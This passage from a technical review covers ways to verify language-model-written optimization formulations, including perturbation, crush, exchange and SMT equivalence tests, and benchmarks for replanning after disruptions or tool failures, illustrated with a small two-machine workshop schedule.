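In the retail problems, goods have a limited shelf life, so a formulation has to track stock by age. If it doesn't set the opening stock of older goods to zero, the solver can sell goods the retailer never bought, and the total cost falls to almost zero. Models also often reversed the rule about which product may replace another. In pilot experiments, four leading models made this mistake about 35% of the time.

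### The right optimal value from the wrong formulation

Most benchmarks check a formulation by comparing its optimal value with a stored answer, but a faulty formulation can pass this check. In the workshop problem, suppose a model includes M2's outage but writes hours 3 to 5 into the program as fixed numbers, so changing the input has no effect. For the original outage, the program still correctly returns plan Q, which ends at hour 6.

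Now the outage moves to hours 0 to 2. The best possible plan still ends at hour 6, for example with J2 and J3 on M1 and J1 on M2 from hour 2. The program still returns 6, which matches the stored answer. But its plan is still Q, which runs J2 on M2 from hour 0, during the outage.

The table gives the finishing times for several outages. "All hours" means the whole period that the formulation covers.

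| Outage | Correct formulation | Outage left out | Outage fixed at hours 3–5 on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| M2, hours 3–5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| M2, hours 0–2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| M2, all hours | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Both machines, all hours | infeasible | 5 | 6 |

Coincidences like this are common. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made small changes to formulations and proved that 10,781 of the edited versions no longer described the same problem. Comparing optimal values missed 43.8% of these changes. It missed more than half of the deleted constraints, because a constraint can often be deleted without changing the optimum for a given set of numbers.

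Outputs from language models contain the same kind of hidden error. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 6,292 such outputs. For some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the right optimal value still contained an error. They divide errors into 83 types: 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the code. They also check separately whether the written formulation matches the text and whether the code matches the written formulation. In the workshop example, omitting the M2 outage is a constraint error if the written formulation lacks it, and a code error if only the code does.

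Stored answers can also be wrong. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 15 to 54% in the annotations of existing benchmarks. New problems usually have no stored answer, so several research groups have looked for checks that work without one.

### Changing a number and solving again

One such check is to alter a number in the problem, solve it again and see whether the answer changes. Lian and colleagues' system, also called ReLoop, multiplies a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100. If the optimal value then changes by less than 5%, the system flags a possible missing constraint and prompts the language model to repair the program. A change of more than 30% counts as a pass, and the system logs anything in between without requesting a repair.

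In the workshop, taking M2 out of service for all hours should raise the finishing time from 5 to 9, because M1 has to do all the work. If the formulation leaves out the outage, the finishing time stays at 5, which reveals the error.

The benefit depended on the kind of error. On MAMO-ComplexLP, adding this test raised Claude Opus 4.6's share of correct programs from 75.4% to 79.8%. Repairs corrected 11 programs and broke 2 that had been correct. On RetailOpt-190, adding the test left the share at 31.1%. Lian and colleagues explain that most of the remaining incorrect programs there had the wrong overall structure, but their outputs still changed plausibly when the numbers changed. ReLoop as a whole raised Claude's share there from 22.6% to 31.1%, but the gain came from asking the model to work out the formulation in stages before writing code.

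The test also can't detect a wrong coefficient, because a program that uses a delivery cost of $40 instead of $4 still reacts when demand changes. The language model that wrote the program also lists the constraints to test, so it may overlook the same constraint both times.

The test can also flag correct formulations. Suppose the tester takes M2 out of service from hour 5 onwards. Plan P finishes at hour 5, so the correct optimum doesn't change, and a test that requires it to change would flag a correct formulation. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove that no threshold solves this, because a test with any threshold above zero flags some correct formulations and a test with a threshold of zero never flags anything. Their own version of the threshold test flagged 54.9% of 326 correct formulations.

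A false alarm in ReLoop doesn't always do damage, because the system undoes any repair that shifts the optimal value by more than 4%. But a person who had to investigate each alarm would waste a lot of time on the false ones.

### Tests that a correct formulation always passes

Li and Hai avoid thresholds by testing only for effects that changing a number must have in a correct formulation. They treat a problem text as describing a family of problems, one for each possible set of numbers. The text gives each number a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. Once the tester knows a number's role, they can use optimization theory to predict some effects of changing it without knowing the correct optimum.

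A direction test changes a limit in the problem and checks that the optimum doesn't move the wrong way. Raising a capacity can't make the optimum worse, because every plan that was feasible before is still feasible, and raising a requirement can't make it better, because that can only rule plans out. In an example from Li and Hai, raising a budget from 200 to 401 increased the minimum cost from 3,540 to 3,890. A larger budget can't force anyone to spend more, so this formulation must be wrong.

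In the workshop, a longer outage can't lead to an earlier finish, so a formulation fails the direction test if lengthening the outage makes its finishing time earlier. Both faulty formulations in the table pass because their finishing times never change. Moving the outage from hours 3–5 to hours 0–2 doesn't work as a direction test, since the move makes some plans feasible and others infeasible.

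A **crush test** sets a capacity to zero, or a requirement to a huge value, so that a correct formulation has no feasible solution. In the workshop's integer program, each machine can run 1 job per hour, and an outage reduces this capacity to 0. If both machines are out for all hours, no job can run but every job still has to, so the solver must return "infeasible" for a correct formulation. It returns 5 for the formulation without the outage and 6 for the one with the fixed outage, so both fail.

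The tester must first prove that the changed problem has no solution. Taking only M2 out for all hours wouldn't be a crush test, because M1 can finish everything by hour 9. Each rule also needs its own test. A formulation that allows jobs to overlap would still pass the test with both machines out, but the tester can expose it by adding a deadline of hour 4, which no feasible plan can meet. With that deadline, a correct formulation is infeasible, while one that allows overlap accepts plan R.

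An **exchange test** swaps all the numbers of two items that play exactly the same role in the problem, which can't change the optimum. Suppose a formulation mistakenly doubles the length of J3. It then schedules jobs of 4, 3 and 4 hours, which takes 7 hours. The tester swaps the lengths of J1 and J3, so that J1 takes 2 hours and J3 takes 4. The workshop still has the same three job lengths, so the correct optimum is still 5 hours. But the faulty formulation now schedules jobs of 2, 3 and 8 hours and returns 8, and the change from 7 to 8 exposes the error. A direction test would have missed it, because making J3 longer still never leads to an earlier finish.

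Li and Hai use several other tests of this kind. For example, if an activity becomes expensive enough, the optimum must be the same as if that activity were removed. If a problem only minimises costs and all its requirements fall to zero, the minimum cost must be zero, provided that doing nothing is then allowed. A full set of tests averaged 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formulation. The formulations were small, so the same tests would take longer on a large schedule.

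### What these tests find and miss

Li and Hai created 6,947 faulty formulations by inserting single errors into their 326 correct ones. Their tests flagged none of the correct formulations and detected 56.1% of what they call the core errors (the first five rows of the table below). The tests could use a correct description of the problem's structure in the "with reference" column but not in the "without reference" column.

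| Error | Detected with reference | Detected without reference | Detected by threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Part of the objective missing | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
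| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| *Correct formulations flagged* | *0.0%* | *0.0%* | *54.9%* |

The threshold test detects more errors of most kinds, but it also flags more than half of the correct formulations, so its 56.4% detection rate for reversed objectives is hardly better than its false alarm rate.

The 0.0% for missing constraints matters most in practice, because leaving out the M2 outage is this kind of error. A crush test needs a proof that the changed problem has no solution, and that proof can't come from a formulation that lacks the constraint. With a reference, the tests detected all 270 missing constraints for which such a proof existed. A tester without a reference can still write some crush tests by hand. In the workshop, for example, it is obvious that no job can run when both machines are out.

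Some errors pass all these tests. Doubling every cost in the objective goes undetected, but this is harmless because the best plan stays the same. An unnecessary constraint also goes undetected if it never rules out a plan that matters in the cases tested, and it could cause problems later with different numbers. If a formulation multiplies a single number by a constant factor, almost the only way to detect the error is an exchange test, which requires another item with the same role.

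Rules without a number of their own are also hard to test. In Li and Hai's example, a bakery chain must choose which of three depots to operate, and the correct minimum cost is $2,760 a week. When they deleted the rule that the Brook depot can ship goods only if the chain operates it, the calculated minimum fell to $2,150, and none of the tests detected the error.

The zero false alarm rate also depends on reading each number's role correctly. In a more realistic trial, a language model extracted the roles from the text, and the tests flagged 155 of the 562 formulations that had the right optimal value. Li and Hai examined all 155 and found that 119 were faithful to the text and had been flagged because the extracted roles were wrong. Another 31 had both wrong roles and an unrelated error in the formulation, and only 5 alarms pointed to the actual error. Skipping a test when the formulation's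 use of a number didn't fit the extracted role cut the alarms from 155 to 13, but it also cut the share of wrong formulations detected from 27.6% to 15.9%.

Asking a language model to judge the formulation finds more errors than Li and Hai's tests. On a smaller set of 132 faulty and 60 correct formulations, DeepSeek-V4-flash detected 91.7% of the faulty ones but wrongly rejected 20.0% of the correct ones. Taking the majority verdict of five answers improved these figures to 93.2% and 11.7%. Li and Hai's tests, with a reference, detected 47.7% of the faulty formulations and wrongly rejected none of the correct ones. The two methods work well together, since a failed test proves an error if the roles are right, while a negative verdict from the language model is a good reason for a person to check the formulation.

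### Comparing two feasible regions exactly

A language model often writes out a formulation in mathematical notation and then turns it into code. ORSMT, the system that Zhang and colleagues developed, checks whether the two describe the same problem. It translates both into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The system asks the solver two questions about the feasible plans:

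1. Is there a plan that the written formulation allows and the code forbids?
2. Is there a plan that the code allows and the written formulation forbids?

If the solver proves that the answer to both questions is no, the two feasible sets are identical. Otherwise it returns a plan that belongs to only one of them.

Suppose the written formulation for the workshop has the outage at hours 0 to 2, but the code still has it at hours 3 to 5. For the first question, the solver could return the plan with J2 and J3 on M1 and J1 on M2 from hour 2 to 6, which the code forbids. For the second question, it could return plan Q. Both versions have an optimal value of 6, so comparing optimal values would not reveal the mismatch.

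Both questions are needed. If the code is stricter than the written formulation, the formulation also allows every plan the code allows, so asking only the second question would miss the difference. A check in one direction missed 53.2% of the 10,781 changed formulations. ORSMT also checks whether the two versions ever rank a pair of plans differently, which would reveal a difference in the objective.

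In the benchmark problem IndustryOR 71, a company chooses how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to use, and the written formulation and the code disagree on one constraint. The formulation requires at least as many planes as boats, while the code requires at least as many boats as planes. The best plan uses 89 trains and nothing else, so both versions give the correct optimal value of 623. ReLoop accepted the program with full confidence. ORSMT found that a plan with one plane and nothing else was feasible only in the written version, and that a plan with one boat and one train was feasible only in the code. If planes became much more profitable, the two versions would have different optimal plans.

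Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT on 3,034 problems, using formulations and code from six Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The written formulation and the code provably matched in 43.2% of the 18,204 outputs before ORSMT's repairs and in 88.2% after them. The share of outputs that both matched and had a correct answer rose from 25.2% to 40.2%.

Most of the jump to 88.2% came from a step in which ORSMT discarded one version and regenerated it from the other, which made the two agree almost automatically. This step brought the number of matching pairs to 15,724. Of those, 1,717 had no feasible solution, although only two of the benchmark's 3,034 problems are truly infeasible. Even after all repairs, fewer than half of the matching pairs gave a correct answer. The rise in correct answers, from 27.1% to 40.2%, is a better measure of how much the repairs would help a user.

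The models are also fairly old and small, and the best of them, with 72 billion parameters, needed less help because its match rate was already 67.7% before repair. The method works only for linear formulations and can be slow on large ones. With a ten-second limit, it returned a verdict for 94.6% of the problems, but for only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints.

A tester can do a simpler version of this check by hand, using plans already known to be feasible or infeasible. For the workshop with the outage at hours 0 to 2, the tester fixes the start times and machines to those of plan Q and runs the solver. If the formulation is correct, the solver must return "infeasible". The tester then repeats this with a plan known to be feasible, which the solver must accept. According to Li and Hai, a system called VRPCoder tests vehicle-routing programs this way, using both feasible routes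 and routes that break exactly one rule.

### Requirements missing from the text or misread throughout

A written formulation and its code can match and both be wrong. In the problem MAMO easy 20, a company has to choose how many of four tour packages to offer at the lowest cost, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. A small Qwen model left both quality requirements out of the written formulation and the code, so the cheapest plan was to offer no tours, at a cost of zero. ORSMT first repaired a different mismatch between the two versions, but the answer was still zero once they agreed. The cost rose to the correct 16,300 only after a review against the original text restored the quality requirements.

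ORSMT can also check individual requirements from the text, but someone has to state them formally first. In a separate check of 654 pairs, the requirements came from the benchmarks' reference formulations, which a new problem would not have. ORSMT confirmed all the requirements for 293 pairs and could not reach a decision on 232.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model compare formulations with the text line by line. It flagged 410 of 576 formulations that gave incorrect answers, but also 373 of 876 that gave correct ones. The system adopted 231 of the resulting revisions, and correct answers in those cases rose from 134 to 174. So the review helped find possible errors, but a flag was weak evidence that a formulation was wrong.

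A consistent misreading is even harder to detect. Suppose a model's formulation lets the workshop's jobs pause during an outage and resume afterwards. With M2 out from hour 3 to hour 5, the optimal value is 6, the same as for the correct formulation. A longer outage never leads to an earlier finish, and the problem is infeasible when both machines are out for all hours, so the formulation passes the direction and crush tests. If the written formulation and the code both allow pausing, ORSMT confirms that they match. But the solver may return a plan that interrupts J1 on M2 for two hours, which the workshop can't carry out.

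A validator would reject that plan if the person who wrote the validator had read the text correctly, so it helps if they work from the original text before looking at the model's formulation. The tester can also solve a few small cases by hand, choosing ones where likely misreadings would change the answer. For example, a case with only J1, only M2 and the same outage shows whether the formulation lets jobs pause, because J1 would finish earlier if it could pause.

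None of these checks can detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. If J3 needs an operator who goes home at hour 5, and the description doesn't mention this, plan Q will pass every test even though J3 runs on M1 from hour 4 to hour 6. Someone who knows the workshop might notice the problem in the schedule, so it is worth showing them a few of the solver's plans before relying on the formulation.

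## Designing the changes a plan is tested against

A model that handles M2's outage well may still miss a cheaper option or accept an impossible deadline. To test for all these faults, a tester has to choose what to change, when to change it, how many changes to make at once, and whether to tell the model about them.

### What can change

Bi (2026), in *CASCADE*, studies replanning in factories and supply chains, using optimization models instead of language models. There, a disruption is an event that alters capacities, lead times, costs or demands. A test of plans also needs new options and new rules. These kinds of change have different effects on the feasible set:

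- Losing a resource or adding a constraint can only remove plans from the set. The old plan may stop working, and the optimum can't improve.
- A new option can only add plans. The old plan still works but may no longer be the best.
- A change in costs leaves the set as it was and reorders the plans in it.
- A change of goal can do any of these. A new order leaves the old plan incomplete, while a cancelled order leaves it with unnecessary work.

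Here is what some of these changes do to plan P, which runs J1 on M1 and then J2 and J3 on M2, finishing at hour 5.

| Change | Kind | Plan P afterwards | New optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 out, hours 3–5 | resource | infeasible | hour 6 |
| M2 out, hours 5–7 | resource | feasible and optimal | hour 5 |
| A third machine, M3 | new option | feasible, gap 25% | hour 4 |
| A surcharge for using M2 | cost | feasible, gap 6% | $66 |
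| Deadline at hour 5 | constraint | feasible and optimal | hour 5 |
| A new 1-hour job, J4 | goal | infeasible, J4 is missing | hour 5 |
| M2 out, hours 3–5, and deadline at hour 5 | resource and constraint | infeasible | no feasible plan |

With a third machine, each job can run on its own machine, and the last job ends at hour 4. No plan can do better, because J1 alone takes 4 hours. Plan P breaks no rule, so a validator would still accept it, but its gap is now (5 − 4) / 4, or 25%. Only a comparison with the new optimum shows that the model failed to use M3.

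For the surcharge, suppose every hour until the last job ends costs $10, and each hour of running M2 now costs an extra $4. Plan P costs $50 plus $20, or $70. Swapping the two machines' work leaves M2 with only J1's 4 hours and reduces the total to $66.

In the last row, the jobs need 9 machine-hours but only 8 are available before the deadline, so the right answer is a refusal. Either change alone leaves a feasible plan (P for the deadline, Q for the outage), so a test set made only of these single changes would never require a refusal.

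A test set needs all of these outcomes, including changes that leave the old plan optimal. Without those, a model that rewrites the plan after every change would lose no points for doing so. The set also needs changes that make the problem unsolvable, so that a model that always offers a plan loses points.

### Timing, number and notice

A change during execution creates a different problem from the same change announced beforehand. Suppose M2 is out from hour 4 to hour 6. If the outage is announced at hour 0, the workshop can run J1 on M2 and the other two jobs on M1, and still finish at hour 5. If M2 instead fails without warning at hour 4 of plan P, J1 and J2 are finished, but J3 is only halfway through and has to start again on M1, where it ends at hour 6. No plan can do better from that point, so the gap is zero. A tester who compared this result with the optimum for the announced outage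 would penalize the model by 20% for not planning around a failure it could not have known about. The changed problem must therefore include the state at the time of the change, with finished work fixed.

Testing changes one at a time can miss the effects they have in combination. The outage from hour 3 to hour 5 raises the optimum to 6, but if M3 arrives as well, the optimum is 4. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) therefore tests revised travel plans under both single and compound disruptions.

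When a test applies several changes in sequence and the model answers the first with an infeasible plan, the second change tests how well it repairs a faulty plan. The tester can start each step from a plan known to be feasible, which keeps the steps comparable. Letting errors carry over is closer to real use, but then a low score at the third step may come from a mistake at the first.

A test can also present the change to the model in several ways. The prompt can state that M2 will be out from hour 3 to hour 5, or give a list of free machines that no longer includes M2. Alternatively, the model can get an error message only when it tries to start J3. The hardest case is a false report from M2 that J3 is finished after ten minutes, because it looks like a normal answer. A model that fails in this last case may be able to replan but not have detected that it needs to, so it helps to record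 separately whether the model detected the change and whether its new plan works.

### Labelling changed problems with a solver

The most reliable way to label a changed problem is to solve it again. The solver finds the new optimum or proves that no feasible plan exists, and the validator checks the old plan against the new rules. If the solver runs out of time, the label is uncertain, and the tester should either leave the problem out or report a range for the gap.

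Solving thousands of variants can take a long time. Sensitivity analysis reduces the work by finding how far a number can move before the best plan changes. If the surcharge for M2 is t dollars per hour, the schedule with only J1 on M2 costs 50 + 4t. Running only J2 there (plan Q) costs 60 + 3t, running only J3 there costs 70 + 2t, and running everything on M1 costs 90. The first schedule is at least as cheap as the others for every surcharge from $0 to $10, so the tester knows the best plan for any value in that range without solving the problem again.

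Solvers compute such ranges automatically for linear programs. These ranges don't generally hold for problems with whole-number decisions, which include most schedules. For these problems, the tester has to compare the alternatives, as above, or solve the problem again.

Tso and colleagues describe a generator for ConstraintBench that has two modes for altering problems. One mode changes numbers only within ranges where the solver certifies that the problem stays feasible. Each problem altered this way is guaranteed to have some feasible plan, but the old plan may still fail, so it has to be checked separately.

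The other mode searches for the point at which the problem becomes infeasible by repeatedly halving the interval between a feasible value and an infeasible one. Suppose M2 in the workshop is unavailable from hour 3 to hour 5. A deadline at hour 9 is feasible and one at hour 4 is not. The tester tries hour 6, which is feasible, and then hour 5, which is not. These last two problems differ by only one hour, but a model that refuses whenever a deadline looks tight fails the hour-6 problem, and a model that always produces a schedule fails the hour-5 problem.

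This search works only if loosening the number never makes a feasible problem infeasible. As with the direction tests, this condition holds for a deadline but not for the starting hour of an outage.

For an infeasible problem, the solver Gurobi can also return an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but can if any one of them is removed. In the workshop, the set would include the outage and the deadline. A tester can use it to check the reason a model gives for refusing, since a model may be right to refuse but cite the wrong constraint.

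### Making groups of changes comparable

In the workshop, 36 different schedules are optimal when there is a third machine, but only two are optimal when M2 is out from hour 3 to hour 5. A model therefore has many more ways to be right in the first case, whether or not it accounted for the change. If a model returns an optimal plan for 80% of problems with a new machine and 40% of problems with an outage, the gap may not mean that it handles new options better than losses.

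To separate the two explanations, the tester can run a control in which the model gets each changed problem with no old plan and no mention of a change. If the scores are then 85% and 45%, having to revise a plan lowers the score by 5 points in both groups, and the 40-point difference between the groups comes from the problems themselves.

It also helps to build every group from the same base problems and match the groups on properties that don't depend on the model, such as the number of jobs, the solver's running time and the distance from infeasibility. Tso and colleagues are working on a way to set that distance, for instance by capping the budget at 1.15 times the lowest possible cost, which makes any plan that costs more than that infeasible.

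Without such matching, groups can differ greatly in difficulty. Tso and colleagues state that they did not calibrate ConstraintBench's domains to a uniform difficulty, and feasible plans were common in facility location but almost absent in crew assignment. If a test set drew most of its cost changes from facility location and most of its resource changes from crew assignment, comparing the two kinds of change would in effect compare the domains.

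### Tests that add constraints

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* presents CoPE, a benchmark that adds one sentence to a standard planning problem. In one example, a red block stands on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one, which takes four actions. If the added sentence puts all the blocks on the table at the start, two actions are enough. A rule that the yellow block must move immediately after the red one lengthens the plan to six actions, and a ban on stacks of more than one block makes the goal impossible.

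CoPE includes 100 constraints written by researchers for Blocksworld and 100 for CoinCollector, in which an agent looks for a coin in a house. Adding a one-sentence constraint roughly halved the share of correct plans, both when models wrote plans directly and when they wrote formulations for a solver. The plans are checked with VAL, a plan validator, so the score measures feasibility exactly, but CoPE does not score optimality.

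The constraint is usually in the prompt from the start, so there is no old plan to revise. In one variant, the model first writes a formulation without the constraint and then edits it, which is closer to a real change. Some constraints also make the shortest plan longer, which may explain part of the fall in scores.

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) uses a better-matched design. It gives GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the same 120 travel requests, either with all constraints at once or with one or two held back for later turns. Each request ends with the same set of constraints, so only their order differs.

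The order of the constraints mattered most for the budget, which depends on the whole trip. When all constraints came at once, GPT-4o kept to the budget in 52% of cases and Llama in 44%. When the budget came last, in a second turn, these figures rose to 63% and 67%. When the budget came first and a constraint on something like the hotel room came last, they were 47% and 45%. The models apparently changed the hotel or restaurant without adding up the costs again. Both models are now old, but the same test would work on newer ones.

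In another 134 scenarios, the new turn contained only a preference that did not fit within the budget, such as trying a certain cuisine "if possible". The models should have kept to the budget, but GPT-4o exceeded it to satisfy the preference in 59% of cases, and Llama did so in 62%.

The benchmark's score is the share of constraints that the plans satisfy, which gives partial credit, so it is not a feasibility rate. Oh and colleagues do not measure optimality. Their constraints, such as budgets and room types, are simple enough for a program to check. They tested only added constraints, not revised ones, so that every request stayed solvable. As a result, the benchmark has no requests that a model should refuse.

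*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) hides each constraint until the model breaks it. One of its 307 household tasks is to remove the wrinkles from a suit. If the plan uses an iron, the model may learn that there is no iron at home, or that the user is worried about tools that get very hot. The model then revises its plan. The test ends when a plan breaks no constraint, when the turns run out, or when the model goes two turns without breaking any new constraint. In the main version, tasks average about 20 constraints on what is available and 22 on what the user wants.

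Language models judge whether a plan breaks a constraint. They also rate it from 1 to 5 for tool availability, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety, and a plan counts as correct only if it averages at least 4 on each. So the benchmark scores a loose form of feasibility, not optimality. Liu and colleagues report that human annotators largely agreed with the ratings.

The best model, GPT-5, produced a correct plan for 67.75% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 34.53%, although 91.21% of its attempts ended with a plan that broke no constraint. Most of its failures were therefore plans that met the constraints set by the user and the household but, in the judges' view, would not do the job well enough. Forgetting explains little of the models' failures, since repeating all the revealed constraints at every turn raised accuracy by less than 3% for three of four models.

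Constraints from the user lowered scores more than constraints from the household. Liu and colleagues suggest that one preference can exclude many tools, which is the matching problem described above. "No iron" rules out one tool, while "nothing very hot" also rules out a steamer and a hairdryer. The user and household groups have similar numbers of constraints but probably exclude very different numbers of plans.

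Two models can also face different changes on the same task, because each model's plan determines which constraints appear. This is realistic, but it makes their scores harder to compare than scores from a fixed list of changes.

### Tests that disrupt schedules and journeys

An early replanning test of this kind moved a block partway through a Blocksworld plan. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) adds a version for Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. The plan runs until a package is in a truck or an aeroplane, and then the test moves the package to a random location other than its destination. The prompt describes the change, and a validator checks whether the new plan reaches the goal from there, so the test measures feasibility but not optimality.

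After a change, GPT-4 found a feasible new plan for 289 of 600 Blocksworld problems (48%), compared with 206 of 600 (34%) when it planned from the beginning. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a similar difference for the original GPT-3, with 47 feasible plans after a change and 6 without one. It is more likely that the changed problems were easier, perhaps because part of the work was already done, than that adapting a plan is easier than making one. PlanBench has no control that presents the changed state as a new problem, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

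*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) describes eleven problems, several of which come with and without disruptions. In one, a family has to get everyone home for a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner while someone stays with the turkey. The father's flight, due in Boston at 1 p.m., is delayed until 4 p.m. The planner can learn this at 10 a.m., when the plane should have taken off. Geng and Chang say that existing systems based on language models reacted only at 1 p.m., wasting three hours. A test that records only the final plan could miss this fault, so it should also score when the planner reacts.

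In a worked ride-sharing example without disruptions, three cars are available to take four passengers to the airport. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both met every deadline but used all three cars and drove 123 km, while the best plan uses two cars and covers 87 km. Their plans were feasible but 41% longer than the best one, so testers need a baseline for optimality before they close any roads.

REALM-Bench covers both feasibility and optimality, and a program can check its distances, capacities and deadlines. Two of its five dimensions, "coordination" and "adaptation", need precise definitions before anyone can score them consistently. One problem also needs correcting before a solver can label it, because its text specifies a data centre with 1 million graphics processors while its table gives a target of 100,000.

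*ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025) adds workshop disruptions, such as machine failures, delayed jobs and late orders, to an established set of job-shop problems. After a disruption, its system of several language-model agents first tries a repair near the fault, such as a retry or a short delay, and then reorders the queues at the machines if the benefit outweighs the disturbance. Chang and Gerng report that the system does well under unexpected disruptions. However, the validator inside ALAS is itself an agent, and a test should not depend on the judgement of the system it tests. A separate program can check both the feasibility and the finishing time of a job-shop schedule.

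Chang and Gerng argue that conventional solvers often falter when conditions change, partly because replanning from scratch can move many jobs after a small fault. This is a good reason to measure plan stability, but it doesn't show that solvers can't handle disruptions. A solver can keep finished work fixed, solve the rest again and penalize moving jobs. A fair test of a repair system needs such a solver as a baseline, with the same time limit.

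Travel benchmarks have moved in the same direction. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) cites TripTide, a benchmark for adapting travel plans to disruptions. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to write and revise minute-by-minute itineraries over several turns, with a language model simulating the traveller's experience, including fatigue. The models tended to produce trips that were technically feasible but exhausting and far from the traveller's stated preferences. Using a language model to judge fatigue is understandable because no validator can measure it exactly, but opening hours and connections should still be checked exactly.

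### Tests in which tools fail

Many language models now carry out plans themselves by calling software tools, and a tool can fail halfway through. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze around such failures. (They also mention STT-Arena, another 2026 benchmark, which tests replanning when disruptions affect places and times.)

ToolMaze has 400 base tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. The faults differ in whether the tool returns an error message or a wrong answer in the correct format, such as a negative number of items in stock, and in whether the fault lasts or disappears after the first call. The model only has to try again after a temporary fault, but it has to find another route after a lasting one. If there is no other route, the model succeeds by stopping and saying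 so.

The fault affects whichever of several equivalent tools the model chooses, so a model can't avoid it by luck. Every model receives the same false answer or error message for a given task. All five conditions use the same tasks, so differences between conditions come from the faults, not the tasks. Most of the other test sets lack this matching.

The table gives success rates for two of the nine models. For the "warned" rows, the prompt included a warning that tools might fail and instructions for recovering.

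| Model | No fault | Error message, temporary | Error message, lasting | Wrong answer, temporary | Wrong answer, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.25% | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.75% | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |

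Without a warning, Gemini and Claude almost always failed when a tool gave a wrong answer that looked normal. The warning alone raised Gemini's success rate after a temporary wrong answer from 6.75% to 43.25%, so many of its failures came from not checking the answer. For Claude, the warning nearly eliminated the effect of a temporary error message. Testers should report the exact wording of any warning, because the warning can change the result more than the choice of model does.

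The two "no fault" figures for each model also roughly show how much results vary by chance. Both runs used the same prompt, because the warning applied only to the conditions with faults, yet the two results for the same model differ by up to 3.5 points among the nine models.

ToolMaze also measures something close to an optimality gap. It compares the number of tool calls after the fault with the smallest number that would have finished the task. A model that makes five calls where four would do has a recovery cost of 0.2, and a model that fails after meeting the fault has a recovery cost of 1. The researchers list all valid routes in advance, so a program can compute the recovery cost without a language model as judge. However, a run that never reaches the faulty tool is averaged in as 0, the best possible value, so a model that gives up early can look efficient unless the tester also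 checks the success rate.

Zhu and colleagues also sort the tasks into four levels by the number of alternative routes, and recovery worsened from the second level to the fourth. They attribute this to longer chains of steps and more routes to search. The average task grew from 5.75 steps to 11 between these levels, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

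## Scoring the plan after the change

Once the model has responded to a change, the tester has an old plan, a new plan and a new problem to check them against. Six questions cover the result:

1. Is the old plan still feasible?
2. Is it still optimal?
3. Is the new plan feasible?
4. What is its gap to the new optimum?
5. How much of the old plan does it keep?
6. If no feasible plan exists, did the model refuse?

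Before running the model, the tester can check whether the old plan is still feasible and optimal, which determines what a good response looks like. If the old plan is still optimal, the model should normally return it unchanged. If the solver proves that the changed problem has no solution, only a refusal is correct. The gap and the preservation rate (the share of the old plan's assignments that the new plan keeps) apply only to feasible new plans.

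This example scores plan P against the M2 outage from hour 3 to hour 5, which moves the optimum to hour 6. An assignment here is a job's machine and starting hour.

| Response | Feasible | Last job ends | Gap | Assignments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P, unchanged | no | – | – | – |
| J3 moves to M1 and runs after J1 (plan Q) | yes | 6 | 0% | 2 of 3 |
| J3 moves to M1 and runs before J1 | yes | 6 | 0% | 1 of 3 |
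| J3 waits on M2 until hour 5 | yes | 7 | 17% | 2 of 3 |
| "No feasible plan exists" | wrong refusal | – | – | – |

Plan P keeps all of its own assignments, so a tester who measured preservation first would rank it above every feasible plan. Both feasible schedules that end at hour 6 have a gap of zero, but running J3 first delays the end of J1 from hour 4 to hour 6, which matters if a customer is coming to collect J1 at hour 4.

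The definition of an assignment can change how the schedules rank. If an assignment records only which machine a job uses, both optimal schedules keep two of three assignments, while the schedule that leaves J3 waiting on M2 keeps all three. The tester therefore has to choose the definition before seeing any results.

### Changes that break nothing

A validator checks whether the old plan still works, but not whether a better one has become possible. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) describes a program that checks both while a plan is running.

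Their method builds on A*, a search that ranks partial plans by a value, which is the cost so far plus an estimate that never exceeds the actual remaining cost. When the search ends, no partial plan left on its list has a lower value than the finished plan, so none of them can lead to a lower-cost one. The planner saves this list and, for each entry, the conditions under which its actions are possible and a formula for computing its value from the current facts. The planner also includes actions that were impossible at planning time, because a change may make them possible.

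When a fact changes, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain it. It triggers replanning if the old plan no longer works or an alternative now has a lower value.

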